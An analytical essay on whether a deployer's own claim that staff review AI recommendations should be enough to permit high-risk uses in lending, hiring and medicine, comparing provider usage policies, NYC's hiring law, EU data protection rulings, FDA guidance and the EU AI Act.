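# Self-Attested Human Oversight as a Condition for High-Risk AI Deployment

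## What the deployer claims and who relies on it

Hospitals, lenders and employers use AI systems to read scans, score loan applications and rank job candidates. These uses are high-risk because they can seriously affect a person's health, money, work or access to services. Every such system makes some mistakes, and when somebody points them out, the organisation often replies that its own staff check the system's recommendations. Is that reply enough reason to let the organisation go ahead with the system?

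Firms readily say that people oversee their AI. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned a telephone survey of 3,500 businesses in early 2025. Among those that used AI, 84% reported at least some human checking of its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported none, according to the department's *AI Adoption Research* (2026). The sample largely left out hospitals, schools and public bodies, and its most common use of AI was writing text, so the figures cover checks on marketing copy at least as much as checks on credit decisions. The answers came from whoever looks after each firm's technology, and the interviewers did not visit to check them.

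### The parties

The provider is the company that makes an AI model or system available to others. The deployer is the organisation that uses it on patients, borrowers or applicants. A gatekeeper decides whether the deployer may go ahead. The gatekeeper can be a regulator, a purchaser, an insurer or the provider itself, which may require human review in its usage policy. The reviewer examines the AI's recommendation before it takes effect, or afterwards on request. The affected person is the one whose loan, treatment or job depends on that recommendation.

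A fictional lender receives 1,000 loan applications a day, and an AI system it buys from a provider recommends refusing 300 of them. The lender states that its four credit officers review every decision. A fictional hospital uses a tool that flags possible bleeding on head scans, and states that a radiologist reads every scan before anyone acts on the flag. A fictional employer uses software to score 10,000 applicants for 100 jobs, and states that a hiring manager looks at every score. The employer's numbers come from an example in *Key findings* by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

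According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can understand, override and stop it, while Article 26 requires the deployer to assign competent, trained staff with enough authority to do so. The paper reads Article 14 as requiring only that a human be able to override the system. A gatekeeper could therefore conclude from a provider's full compliance that the four officers could overturn a refusal, but whether they ever do is up to the lender. EU legislators have postponed these duties until December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring.

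The provider may have its own legal stake in what the officers do. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), cites a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company relies decisively on that score in making its own decision. A scoring company could therefore be making automated decisions itself if its client's officers merely pass the score along.

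"People check it" can also refer to different people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the overseer who can correct a single output in real time, the developer who watches for a decline in the system's performance, and the compliance officer who enforces rules and contracts. One person may fill more than one of these roles. At the lender, a credit officer who reads an applicant's file before the letter goes out can prevent a wrong refusal, while a risk manager who studies monthly totals may find them useful but cannot prevent that refusal.

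### Three statements in one sentence

In its sentence about its four officers, the lender claims that a review process exists, that the officers carry it out, and that it catches the system's errors. Each claim could be true while the next is false, so each needs its own evidence. A manual, a job description and a working override button are some evidence that the process exists. To show that the officers carry it out, the lender would need records of what they opened, how long they spent and what they changed. Checking whether the officers notice wrong recommendations in the files they read also requires someone who knows independently which recommendations were wrong.

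Rubber-stamping means approving recommendations without examining them, whether from lack of time, authority or motive. Where it happens, a review process exists but staff do not carry it out. The ICO found it when it talked to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Most of them, according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, thought their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at candidates' scores on a dashboard and chose by hand who went forward. The evidence the ICO saw indicated that, in practice, the tools were making the decisions. In its case study, a manager has been trained to review all the scores, which are red, amber or green, but reads the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as rubber-stamped.

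So the same statement can be true only for the people who get through. It can also be sincere, since that employer did train its managers to look at everyone. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* does not show how often this happens. It describes the exercise as voluntary engagement, not an audit or investigation, and the ICO gave no count of employers who had it wrong and did not study what happened to the candidates.

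Management sometimes gives staff a reason to skip proper review. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with their tax records and sent debt notices where the two differed. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, describes the case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but their targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many staff processed them without proper review.

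Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Because of it, staff may carry out the review in full and still miss errors. For example, a credit officer may see a payslip that contradicts the income figure behind a recommended refusal, but refuse the application anyway because they assume the system took the payslip into account. The EDPS describes an experiment in which radiologists at every level of experience showed the same bias.

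Rubber-stamping and automation bias look alike from outside because both produce long runs of agreement between reviewer and machine. The EDPS itself conflates them. It calls the use of a risk-scoring tool by police in Durham, in the north of England, a classic case of automation bias because officers deciding about custody or rehabilitation frequently followed the score. But they would also have followed it frequently if they had not read the files, or if the scores had mostly been right. The difference matters to a gatekeeper because more time helps officers who had no time to read the files, but may do little for those who read them and still defer to the score.

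Gaube and colleagues judge oversight successful if it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe. This is a stricter test than counting corrections, because reviewers can introduce errors of their own. For example, an officer who overturns a sound recommendation makes the lender's decisions worse, even though the override looks diligent in the log.

### Levels of assurance

Self-attestation is a deployer's statement that it meets a condition, which the gatekeeper accepts without an outside check. Verification means that someone other than the deployer checks the statement, using evidence the deployer did not simply write to support it. A gatekeeper can ask for anything from a bare promise to a measured result.

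| What the gatekeeper has | At the lender | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | A ticked box: officers review every decision | Nothing beyond the lender's word |
| Written procedure | A manual on what to read and when to override | A process exists on paper |
| Audit of the procedure's design | An outsider's finding that officers have the files, instructions and powers the manual describes, and that the steps could catch an error | A process exists |
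| Audit of its operation | An outsider's examination of decision logs from past months | Officers carry out the review |
| Measured catch rate | The share of wrong recommendations that officers corrected | The review catches errors |

The last two rows are both needed. A good catch rate on a set of test files shows that the officers can spot errors when they look, but it does not show that they look at every file, which the lender also claimed. It is also unclear whether "every" meant only the 300 recommended refusals or the approvals as well.

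Who measures oversight matters as much as what they measure. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lets EU institutions assess their own oversight, and its items cover much of the same range. They include a documented governance framework, a sample of decision logs (10% of the total, for instance), an independent third-party audit, and deliberately injected anomalies, with a record of how accurately and how fast staff respond. These items are sensible, but a tick beside any of them is still the institution's own claim, and the EDPS warns that the list is not a formal compliance tool. If the lender plants errors among its own files and reports an excellent catch rate, the gatekeeper has a much better-informed self-attestation, but not verification until someone else runs the test or checks the records behind it.

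A signature does not prove that the lender's declaration is true either. *Position* (2026), a proposal for standard, machine-checkable documents about AI risk, distinguishes the integrity of a statement from its truthfulness. Cryptography can guarantee that nobody has altered the declaration since the lender made it, but establishing whether the officers read the files requires external validation. The signature does make it hard for the lender to deny later what it declared.

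Audits also go out of date. An audit of a lender's files from last spring is weak evidence about this winter's if the lender has since halved its review team. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for the safety and security claims of leading AI developers, from audits that cover a limited period to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. A lender's review desk hardly needs the upper levels, but even the lowest is an outside audit, which gives stronger assurance than the written manual that many gatekeepers would be glad to receive.

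### Why gatekeepers accept the claim, and why others object

A gatekeeper may have good reasons to take the lender's word, since checking costs money and there are many deployers. The ICO's guiding principles include removing unnecessary burdens and costs, alongside public trust. Its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites Bank of England figures for 2024 showing that 75% of UK financial firms used AI and that 55% of the applications involved some automated decision-making. Of those automated uses, 62% were rated as low importance. Inspectors who checked every one would spend most of their time on uses where little could go wrong.

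Confidentiality is a harder obstacle. To test the lender's claim properly, an outsider has to see applicants' financial records and the reasons for individual refusals. Testing the hospital's claim would require access to patients' scans. Brundage and his co-authors base their idea of auditing on deep, secure access to non-public information, which a developer can perhaps arrange with one trusted auditor. A provider with thousands of customers cannot expect them all to open their files to it, and many could not lawfully do so without safeguards.

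The deployer also knows its own work best. Its credit officers know which documents applicants tend to forge and which refusals lead to complaints, and a gatekeeper's standard form will miss most of that. Tom Durkin, head of insurance consulting at the firm LCP, similarly argues in *A human in the loop* that a generic checklist is of limited use to actuaries and that the amount of review should depend on the risk. But the claim of human oversight does not itself reassure him, because an AI can build a model in minutes that takes days to review properly. He suggests checking whether reviewers spot known errors in test cases.

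Cost, numbers and confidentiality explain why a gatekeeper does not look at the files, but they are not evidence that the officers do. Of the four reasons, only the deployer's better knowledge bears on whether the claim is true, and the employers the ICO looked at knew less about their own hiring managers than they supposed. They also had a reason not to find out. The ICO observed a tension between using the tools for efficiency and giving each candidate real human attention, which was sharpest when employers were rejecting people. A lender faces the same tension when it buys software to save its officers' time but promises that they will still spend that time on the files.

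Critics therefore want whoever claims human oversight to prove it. An opinion piece in the public-sector magazine GovInsider, *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, argues that an organisation should have to explain exactly what its reviewer controls and what evidence shows that the control works. That seems right for a lender refusing hundreds of people a day, but if the same rule applied to every office that drafts letters with AI, the gatekeeper would have more paperwork than it could handle.

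Another objection applies even if the claim is entirely true. The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), which brings together data protection authorities from around the world, stressed in a resolution that human oversight does not adequately remedy an AI system that is badly designed or misapplied. The EDPS goes further and says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into production until its makers have fixed it. A gatekeeper who asks only about the four officers may never ask how often the scoring system is wrong.

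False reassurance is itself harmful. Gaube and colleagues warn that the mere presence of overseers can create an illusion of control, and that blame for failures can then shift from the organisation to the individual reviewer. The affected person also relies on the claim, usually without having seen it. According to the ICO, 91% of UK adults have concerns about computers making important decisions about them without human involvement, but a rejected applicant has almost no way to find out whether this happened to them. Most of the privacy notices the ICO reviewed were too general to help. Employers who believed their managers were making the decisions had not put in place the specific legal safeguards for automated decisions, although many had ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection.

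## Choosing between accepting the claim and approving each deployer

A lender that builds its scoring system on a general-purpose model must accept the model provider's terms. The provider can require each deployer to apply for approval, or it can publish a rule requiring human review of the output and accept each deployer's claim that it complies. OpenAI has done both, and it now accepts the deployer's claim for lending, hiring and medicine. Anthropic does too, although it checks applicants closely for some other uses.

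### How OpenAI stopped approving applications

According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the company added detailed case-by-case requirements in March 2021 for what developers could build on its models. By November it listed uses it almost always approved and uses it disallowed. In March 2022 it reorganised the document around "App Review", in which developers submitted their product and waited for an answer.

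On 25 October 2022, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval. They still had to submit their applications, but they could go ahead immediately as long as they complied with the policies. On 9 November, OpenAI stopped requiring registration and announced that it would instead monitor for violations, using automated and manual methods. Three weeks later it released ChatGPT, and a team approving each application probably could not have kept up with the developers who followed. But ending registration also meant that OpenAI no longer had a list of who was using its models and for what, which would have taken much less work to maintain than an approval process.

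The version of OpenAI's usage policies that took effect on 20 November 2026 forbids customers from automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. An action is high-stakes if it materially affects a person's rights, safety, access to essential services or similar interests. The sensitive areas include credit, employment, insurance, housing, education and medicine. The version from a year earlier, *Usage policies* (2025), covered only high-stakes "decisions". The new wording adds transactions, submissions and other steps, which matters now that AI agents fill in forms and move money themselves.

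OpenAI does not define human review for these customers, so a credit officer who clicks through 300 refusals in an hour has arguably reviewed them. A separate, slightly stricter rule requires "appropriate involvement" by a licensed professional when a tool gives people tailored advice that requires a licence.

Customers need OpenAI's advance approval for uses in national security, intelligence and law enforcement, where the company also has a much better test of human review. OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships* require human judgment to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal". They warn that reviewers may defer to the system, lack the time to assess its output, or be unable to understand it and step in. OpenAI therefore commits to considering whether a system allows real judgment, and it suggests audit logs where the risk warrants them. All of these warnings apply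 to four credit officers reviewing a daily pile of refusals, but OpenAI's rule for lenders contains no such test.

In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI itself criticised other AI developers for relying primarily on usage policies in national security work, and argued that its own contract, which had more guardrails, protected better against unacceptable use. OpenAI was promoting its own deal at the time, but the criticism also fits its treatment of lending, where the requirement for human review is a line in a usage policy.

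Most companies that sell software built on OpenAI's models do not need approval either. A platform needs OpenAI's approval if it gives third parties direct access to the models, but an application that only uses a model to power its own features does not. A vendor of software for ranking job candidates would normally not need approval.

### What Anthropic requires of the reviewer

Anthropic began by barring businesses from making automated decisions about who qualified for credit, jobs or housing (*Acceptable Use Policy*, 2023). The policy allowed legal, medical and financial advice to consumers if a qualified professional reviewed the content first. The ban was perhaps closer to today's rule than it looks. It did not define "automated", so a lender could have argued that its decisions were not automated because an officer signed them.

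By June 2024, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) had separate requirements for high-risk uses. In August 2025, the company announced in its *Usage policy update* (2025) that these applied only where the model's outputs were consumer-facing, and not between businesses. This made it unclear whether anyone had to review the lender's scores. The clause, which the monitoring service ConductAtlas reproduces in *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements*, covered "subjective decision-making directly affecting individuals or consumers", and a loan refusal is surely that. But applicants never see the score, so the lender, or a firm that sold it the score, could have argued that the output went from one business to another and needed no review.

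The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) removes that argument. Anthropic published it on 8 October 2026, and its heading confirms the reported effective date of 12 November. Its duties now depend on what the recommendation is about, regardless of who reads it first. They cover eleven areas: legal advice, medicine, investment and tax advice, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status and adjudication. Credit expressly includes producing a score that someone else uses to decide. Employment ranges from screening and ranking candidates to setting shifts and dismissing staff.

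In all of these areas, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it. To qualify, that person needs enough training or experience in the field to judge the output, and a licence if the law requires one for the activity. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation and remains responsible for what the deployer delivers or decides. Legal definitions of adequate review are a separate matter, but as a private rule this is fairly demanding. It would exclude a junior clerk who is only allowed to forward refusals and an experienced officer whose manager forbids overrides.

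The deployer must also clearly tell the affected person that AI helped produce the advice or decision, though it need not name Claude or Anthropic. The previous wording required this only when a deployer presented outputs directly to people. Now the deployer must also tell a rejected job applicant who never saw the software's score that AI was involved. This is an improvement, but the applicant won't learn from the disclosure whether a manager read their application.

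Where the law permits, a deployer can act without review on a recommendation to pay an insurance claim, approve cover for care that a clinician has ordered, or grant a healthcare service or public benefit. The outcome must be wholly favourable, which rules out a reduced payment or an approval with conditions.

Loans and jobs are not on that list. If the fictional lender used Claude, its officers would have to review all 1,000 applications a day, including the 700 the system does not recommend refusing. Each of the four officers would have less than two minutes per application in an eight-hour day. If they reviewed only the 300 recommended refusals, they would have a little over six minutes for each. Anyone who saw these figures would doubt the lender's claim, but the policy does not require the lender to send them to Anthropic.

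The exclusions also give the lender some discretion. The duties do not cover internal summaries and analysis that are not themselves the final recommendation, or the application of a fixed rule in which the model exercises no judgment. This is reasonable for a bank that uses Claude to tidy up its notes. However, a summary that omits an applicant's payslip can lead to a refusal just as a low score can, and the lender initially decides whether it has produced a summary or a score.

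Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications. In *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (2026), the German trade writer Patrick Cornelißen reports that, according to Anthropic, the high-risk duties are the same as before and only their scope has become precise. That slightly understates the difference, because the earlier clause did not mention authority to change the output. Cornelißen adds that a deployer's customers and its own lawyers can now cite the explicit text against it. The rules also bind companies that reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud.

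Enforcement has changed more clearly. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that Anthropic used to reserve the right to act if it learned of a violation, and now needs only to suspect one. It can respond with a warning, a limit on use, suspension or termination. The lower threshold helps only if something arouses suspicion, and a skipped review may leave no trace that Anthropic can see.

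### Where providers do check applicants

| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Credit, hiring and medical decisions | Human review required; no application step in the policy | Qualified review and disclosure required; no application step in the policy |
| Law enforcement decisions | Prior approval required | Prohibited, though government customers may negotiate tailored terms |
| Security or biology work that safeguards would otherwise block | Application for biology access | Application for cybersecurity and life-science access |

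The bottom row shows what approval involves. Anthropic's models block some requests that could help an attacker, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains how security professionals can have those blocks relaxed. An individual may have to show a passport or similar document and take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Companies that want to run simulated attacks must provide further evidence, such as a professional accreditation, a redacted report of an earlier test, or a SOC 2 report (an accountant's report on a service company's controls). Anthropic prefers links to public registers that it can check for itself, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough.

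This process fully verifies only some of the requirements. Applicants merely attest to several security controls, including background checks on staff. Anthropic can enforce others through its own software. A customer's workspace stays inactive until its login settings meet the requirements, and a company that exceeds its user limit loses the special access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

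This programme also requires human review in some cases. A security firm that wants to serve clients needs separate approval for each service, and one type is open only if clients receive finished work that the firm's own staff have reviewed. To get approval, the firm describes how the service runs and who operates the model, and names a company officer who signs off. So even in Anthropic's most careful process, the claim that people check the output seems to rest largely on the applicant's description.

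OpenAI has a similar arrangement for biologists. In *Trusted access for biology research*, it asks applicants for verifiable identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and for a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. For its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which is for selected institutions, OpenAI also considers biosafety and security controls. In describing that program, it concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

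That friction helps explain why the checks exist here and not in lending. A biologist whose questions the model refuses to answer has a reason to apply, and the provider can lift the restriction once it is satisfied. Lenders face no such restriction, so to make them apply, a provider would have to start blocking a service they already use, and might lose them to a competitor. The possible harm also differs in scale. One successful attack on a power grid can hurt a whole region at once, while wrongful loan denials hurt people one at a time and seldom make the news.

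Google and Microsoft have also used both approaches between them. The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI barred automated decisions with a "material detrimental impact" on individual rights without human supervision, in areas such as employment, healthcare, finance and housing. Like the OpenAI rule, it did not define supervision. Because it applied only to detrimental decisions, it was narrower than Anthropic's wording and would not have covered most loan approvals. In June 2022, Microsoft began requiring new customers to apply for its facial recognition services and gave existing customers a year to win approval based on their intended use. A large provider can therefore approve deployers use by use, at least for a single narrow technology.

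### What a provider can see

Monitoring works well when the violation is in the text. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week and found that about one in 50,000 contained requests that broke the company's election rules. Those conversations came from its consumer app, and business traffic may be harder to study. But a provider that can find something so rare could surely find customers who ask its model to score loan applicants, and could then count the applications and read the model's recommendations.

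The provider can see the model recommend a refusal, but the rest happens at the lender, so the provider can't see whether an officer opened the file, how long she spent on it or which letter the applicant received. Lenders can send the same traffic whether their officers study every case or approve every recommendation unread.

AI agents are a partial exception. If the lender lets an agent write and send the decision letters, the record of its actions may show each refusal going out seconds after the score, which leaves no time for a review. A gap of ten minutes proves much less, because the letter may have been waiting in a queue.

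The provider often sees less than this. Anthropic has agreements with some customers to retain none of their data. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, so Anthropic restricts its cybersecurity programme there. If the lender buys its scoring from a software company, the provider may see only that company's traffic, with many lenders' applicants mixed together.

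The enforcement Anthropic describes depends on what it can observe. Anthropic says it added examples to its 2026 policy because of misuse in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance, and it mentions state media outlets and commercial firms that used Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. It does not list missing human review among the patterns of misuse. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's requires deployers to keep records of their reviews or produce them on request, so a provider that suspected a deployer of skipping reviews would have to begin by asking that deployer, whose claim it already doubts.

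A deployer can also make its claim to the model itself. The lender might write in its standing instructions that a credit officer checks every output. Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 to guide Claude's behavior, Claude should treat a deployer roughly as an employee treats a fairly trusted employer, giving less benefit of the doubt the more harm an instruction could do. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, ranks a developer's instructions above a user's and below OpenAI's own rules. Both documents cover how far a model should cooperate with the business that deploys it, but neither gives the model a way to check what the credit officers do.

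A model could refuse to score loan applicants unless its instructions mentioned a human reviewer, but deployers would quickly learn to add a sentence mentioning one. The requirement would delay honest lenders who had forgotten the sentence by an afternoon, while barely slowing dishonest ones. It makes more sense for the model to attach its reasons and the conflicting evidence to each recommendation, so that a loan officer who does open the file can check the recommendation against them.

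### Weighing approval against acceptance

Approving each deployer costs money, though perhaps less than one would expect from providers' reluctance to do it. Suppose a provider has 5,000 deployers in high-risk uses and spends two working days on each. That comes to 10,000 days, or about 45 people working for a year. A leading AI company could afford this, but it would have to repeat much of the work as deployers changed their staff and products.

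Spending the money would achieve little if the two days went to checking passports and company numbers. Identity checks suit cybersecurity, where the main risk is that the applicant is an attacker. A lender is usually who it says it is, and the risk is that its officers do not read the files. The employers in the ICO's study believed their own account, so they would probably have passed an application of this kind. Approval in lending or hiring would need evidence about the review itself, such as decision logs and results on planted errors (cases with a known wrong recommendation, mixed in with real ones). This evidence takes longer to collect and judge.

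Anthropic aims to decide the simplest cybersecurity applications in two days and those for simulated attacks in two weeks, but high demand has delayed the latter. A two-week delay would hardly hurt a lender, which could keep making decisions as it did before. It might do more harm at a hospital. If the hospital's tool does catch bleeding that tired radiologists miss, each week of waiting harms patients, and a gatekeeper should count that harm alongside the harm from a bad review.

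Approval also favours organisations with paperwork. Anthropic lets smaller security firms qualify without the main accreditations, but they must have been registered for at least a year and employ two certified testers. In an earlier October version of the same page, Anthropic lists other reasons it may reject organisations, such as being unable to confirm who they are and what they do. A similar filter in lending could approve a large bank for its excellent manual and reject a small credit union whose two officers read everything.

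Accepting the deployer's claim seems to intrude less on privacy than approving each deployer, but only if the provider does not compensate with closer monitoring. Loan files contain salaries, debts and sometimes illnesses. Storing and searching them to check for human review would expose applicants to a new risk, and the provider still would not see the loan officers at work. It could learn much more from a sample of decision logs with the names removed, which would also expose much less about applicants.

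The benefit of approval depends on how many bad reviews it would stop. If 5% of the lender's 300 daily refusals are wrong, 15 people are wrongly refused each day, or 3,750 in a working year of 250 days. If the officers read nothing, accepting the lender's claim would let all of these refusals through, and so would approving the lender based on its manual. An approval that tested the officers might prevent some of them, but the results should be compared with those of the lender's previous method, which also refused some people wrongly.

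For most lenders and employers, registration without prior approval, an arrangement OpenAI abandoned after fifteen days in 2022, seems a better starting point than either accepting the claim or approving each deployer. A deployer would register its use, state how many cases its reviewers handle and how many reviewers it has, and start at once. Registration would expose claims that fail on simple arithmetic, such as the fictional lender's if it covers all 1,000 applications, and would give the provider a list from which to choose deployers for a proper check. It would not show that anyone reads the files. Prior approval is easier to justify where nobody can undo the harm. A hospital that sends a patient home with an undetected bleed may not be able to correct the mistake, while a lender that discovers a wrongful refusal can still offer the loan.

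## Deciding whether human review takes a use outside the rules

Several laws on automated decisions cover only those that software makes alone or strongly influences. Under such a law, the fictional lender may have no duties if its four officers really make the decisions. It would not have to tell applicants about the software, commission an audit or offer an appeal. The lender usually judges for itself whether the law applies, so officials may never learn that the question arose.

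Anthropic's policy requires human review, so a lender whose officers read nothing is breaking a rule that plainly applies to it. A lender that wrongly thinks a law doesn't apply to it is also breaking that law, but it has sent no notices and filed no documents, which are where a regulator would normally start looking. Many of the UK employers in the ICO's study were in this position.

Legislators need some threshold, because a law that covered every decision involving a computer would cover a recruiter who sorts applicants by surname in a spreadsheet. Human control is a natural threshold, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a person controls the decision.

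### New York City's hiring law

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation which an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" discretion in hiring or promotion. The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

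Under rules from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, a tool substantially assists or replaces discretion if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment. The law therefore does not cover an employer that gives the score the same weight as the CV and the interview.

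An employer can easily write equal weight into a manual, but it is hard to observe whether managers apply it. Suppose the fictional employer, with its 10,000 applicants for 100 jobs, interviews 500 people. For those 500, the score may well count for less than the interview. The other 9,500 had no interview, and if a manager only glanced at their scores before rejecting them, the score was the only criterion. An employer thinking of the people it interviewed could honestly conclude that the law did not apply.

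In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents the law requires, to measure what a job seeker could find. The investigators found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

These figures are not enough to tell how many employers broke the law. If half of the 391 used a tool that the law covers, about 195 should have posted an audit, and more than nine in ten of those failed to. If only the 18 that posted audits used such a tool, every employer that had to post an audit did so. An employer with no audit on its website may use no scoring software, or may use it in a way that does not meet the test. A missing notice is even weaker evidence of a violation, because the city lets employers send notices by post or email. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this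 situation, in which employers have so much discretion over whether the law covers them that an outsider who finds no audit or notice cannot call that a violation.

The same discretion may distort the published audits. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. US officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and nearly all the ratios in the published audits were above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but an employer with a bad result also has a strong reason to decide that its managers made the decisions and that the rules therefore don't apply.

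In *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, the New York State Comptroller (2025) examined how the city enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied on complaints and had received two. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department.

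The comparison of 17 cases to one reflects very badly on the department, but the 17 are still only potential violations, for the reason Wright and colleagues give. To establish a violation, the city would have to find out how managers used the score, by requesting records or interviewing them. Waiting for complaints is a particularly poor way to enforce this law, because candidates who received no notice don't know there is anything to complain about.

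### Credit scores and EU data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can also demand human intervention and contest the result. These rules don't apply to decisions that are not solely automated, so it might seem that a lender could avoid them by having an officer sign off on each decision.

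European data protection authorities rejected that reading in guidelines they adopted in 2018. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and routinely applying an automatic profile with no real influence on the result does not count as human involvement. The guidelines leave open who has to prove what the person did, which mattered in a dispute over drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud. Uber said that its risk staff had investigated the drivers first. An Amsterdam district court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found in 2023 that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the staff had.

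The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what information it held about her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

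The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that SCHUFA could itself be making an automated decision if a client "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, which would have no duty to give one, or from the bank, which would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

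SCHUFA defended itself by pointing to human review at another company, and the court responded by looking at what usually happened to people with poor scores. A regulator can check those outcomes far more easily than a credit officer's reasoning. If the fictional lender refuses 298 of the 300 people its software recommends refusing, the software company may fall under Article 22 even if an officer signed every letter.

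The court set no percentage at which a client draws strongly on a score. Loan officers who carefully check reliable scores will still follow most of them, so a high rate of agreement could bring a lender with an excellent review within the ruling. When a lender builds its own scoring system, no separate company produces the score, so the question is again whether the lender's own decision was solely automated.

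### Medical software that a doctor can check

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and many kinds of medical software count as devices. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal from a diagnostic test or monitoring device.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
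- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the developer does not intend them to rely primarily on it.

The fictional hospital's tool fails the first condition because it analyses head scans. It remains a device whether or not a radiologist reads every scan, so the hospital's claim about its radiologists doesn't matter. The exemption could cover a program that reads a patient's record and suggests an antibiotic to a doctor, provided it also shows the test results and the guideline behind the suggestion.

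The fourth condition concerns what a doctor could do. The FDA's guidance recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software works, what data it is based on, how well it performed in validation, and what patient information is missing. A developer can follow all of these recommendations even if the doctor never reads the explanation. The developer also decides for itself whether it qualifies for the exemption and does not have to apply to the FDA.

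The FDA loosened its approach in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2022. Under the earlier version, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options generally fell outside the exemption. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is sensible up to a point, since making software list bad alternatives doesn't help doctors. But a doctor given a single answer can accept it with a click instead of having to choose among options. The FDA warned in the 2022 guidance that automation bias grows in urgent situations because there is too little time to consider anything else.

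A hospital that buys exempt software therefore knows only that the developer believes doctors can check it. The FDA will not have examined whether doctors actually do, so that is left to the hospital.

### The EU AI Act's exemption

The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses, including hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 6(3) exempts a system on that list if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, prepare for an assessment, or detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment in the absence of proper human review.

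A tool that corrects the grammar in a recruiter's finished report could qualify for the exemption, as could one that sorts incoming loan documents into folders. But under the Act, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate things such as someone's reliability, economic situation or performance at work. Most credit scoring and candidate ranking fit this definition, so the fictional lender and employer could not get their scoring systems exempted by describing the scores as preparation for a human assessment.

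Nor does the exemption help the hospital. AI in medical devices becomes high-risk by a separate route, to which Article 6(3) does not apply.

The provider assesses whether its system is exempt, and must document its reasons before selling it. It does not need anyone's permission, but national authorities can ask for the document. It must also register the system in an EU database, so a regulator can see which providers have claimed the exemption and choose some to examine. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing this registration as an unnecessary burden, but Parliament and the Council kept it in the amendments they agreed in 2026. New York City has no such database, and neither the students nor the Comptroller's auditors could tell whether an employer had decided the law did not apply to it or had never heard of the law.

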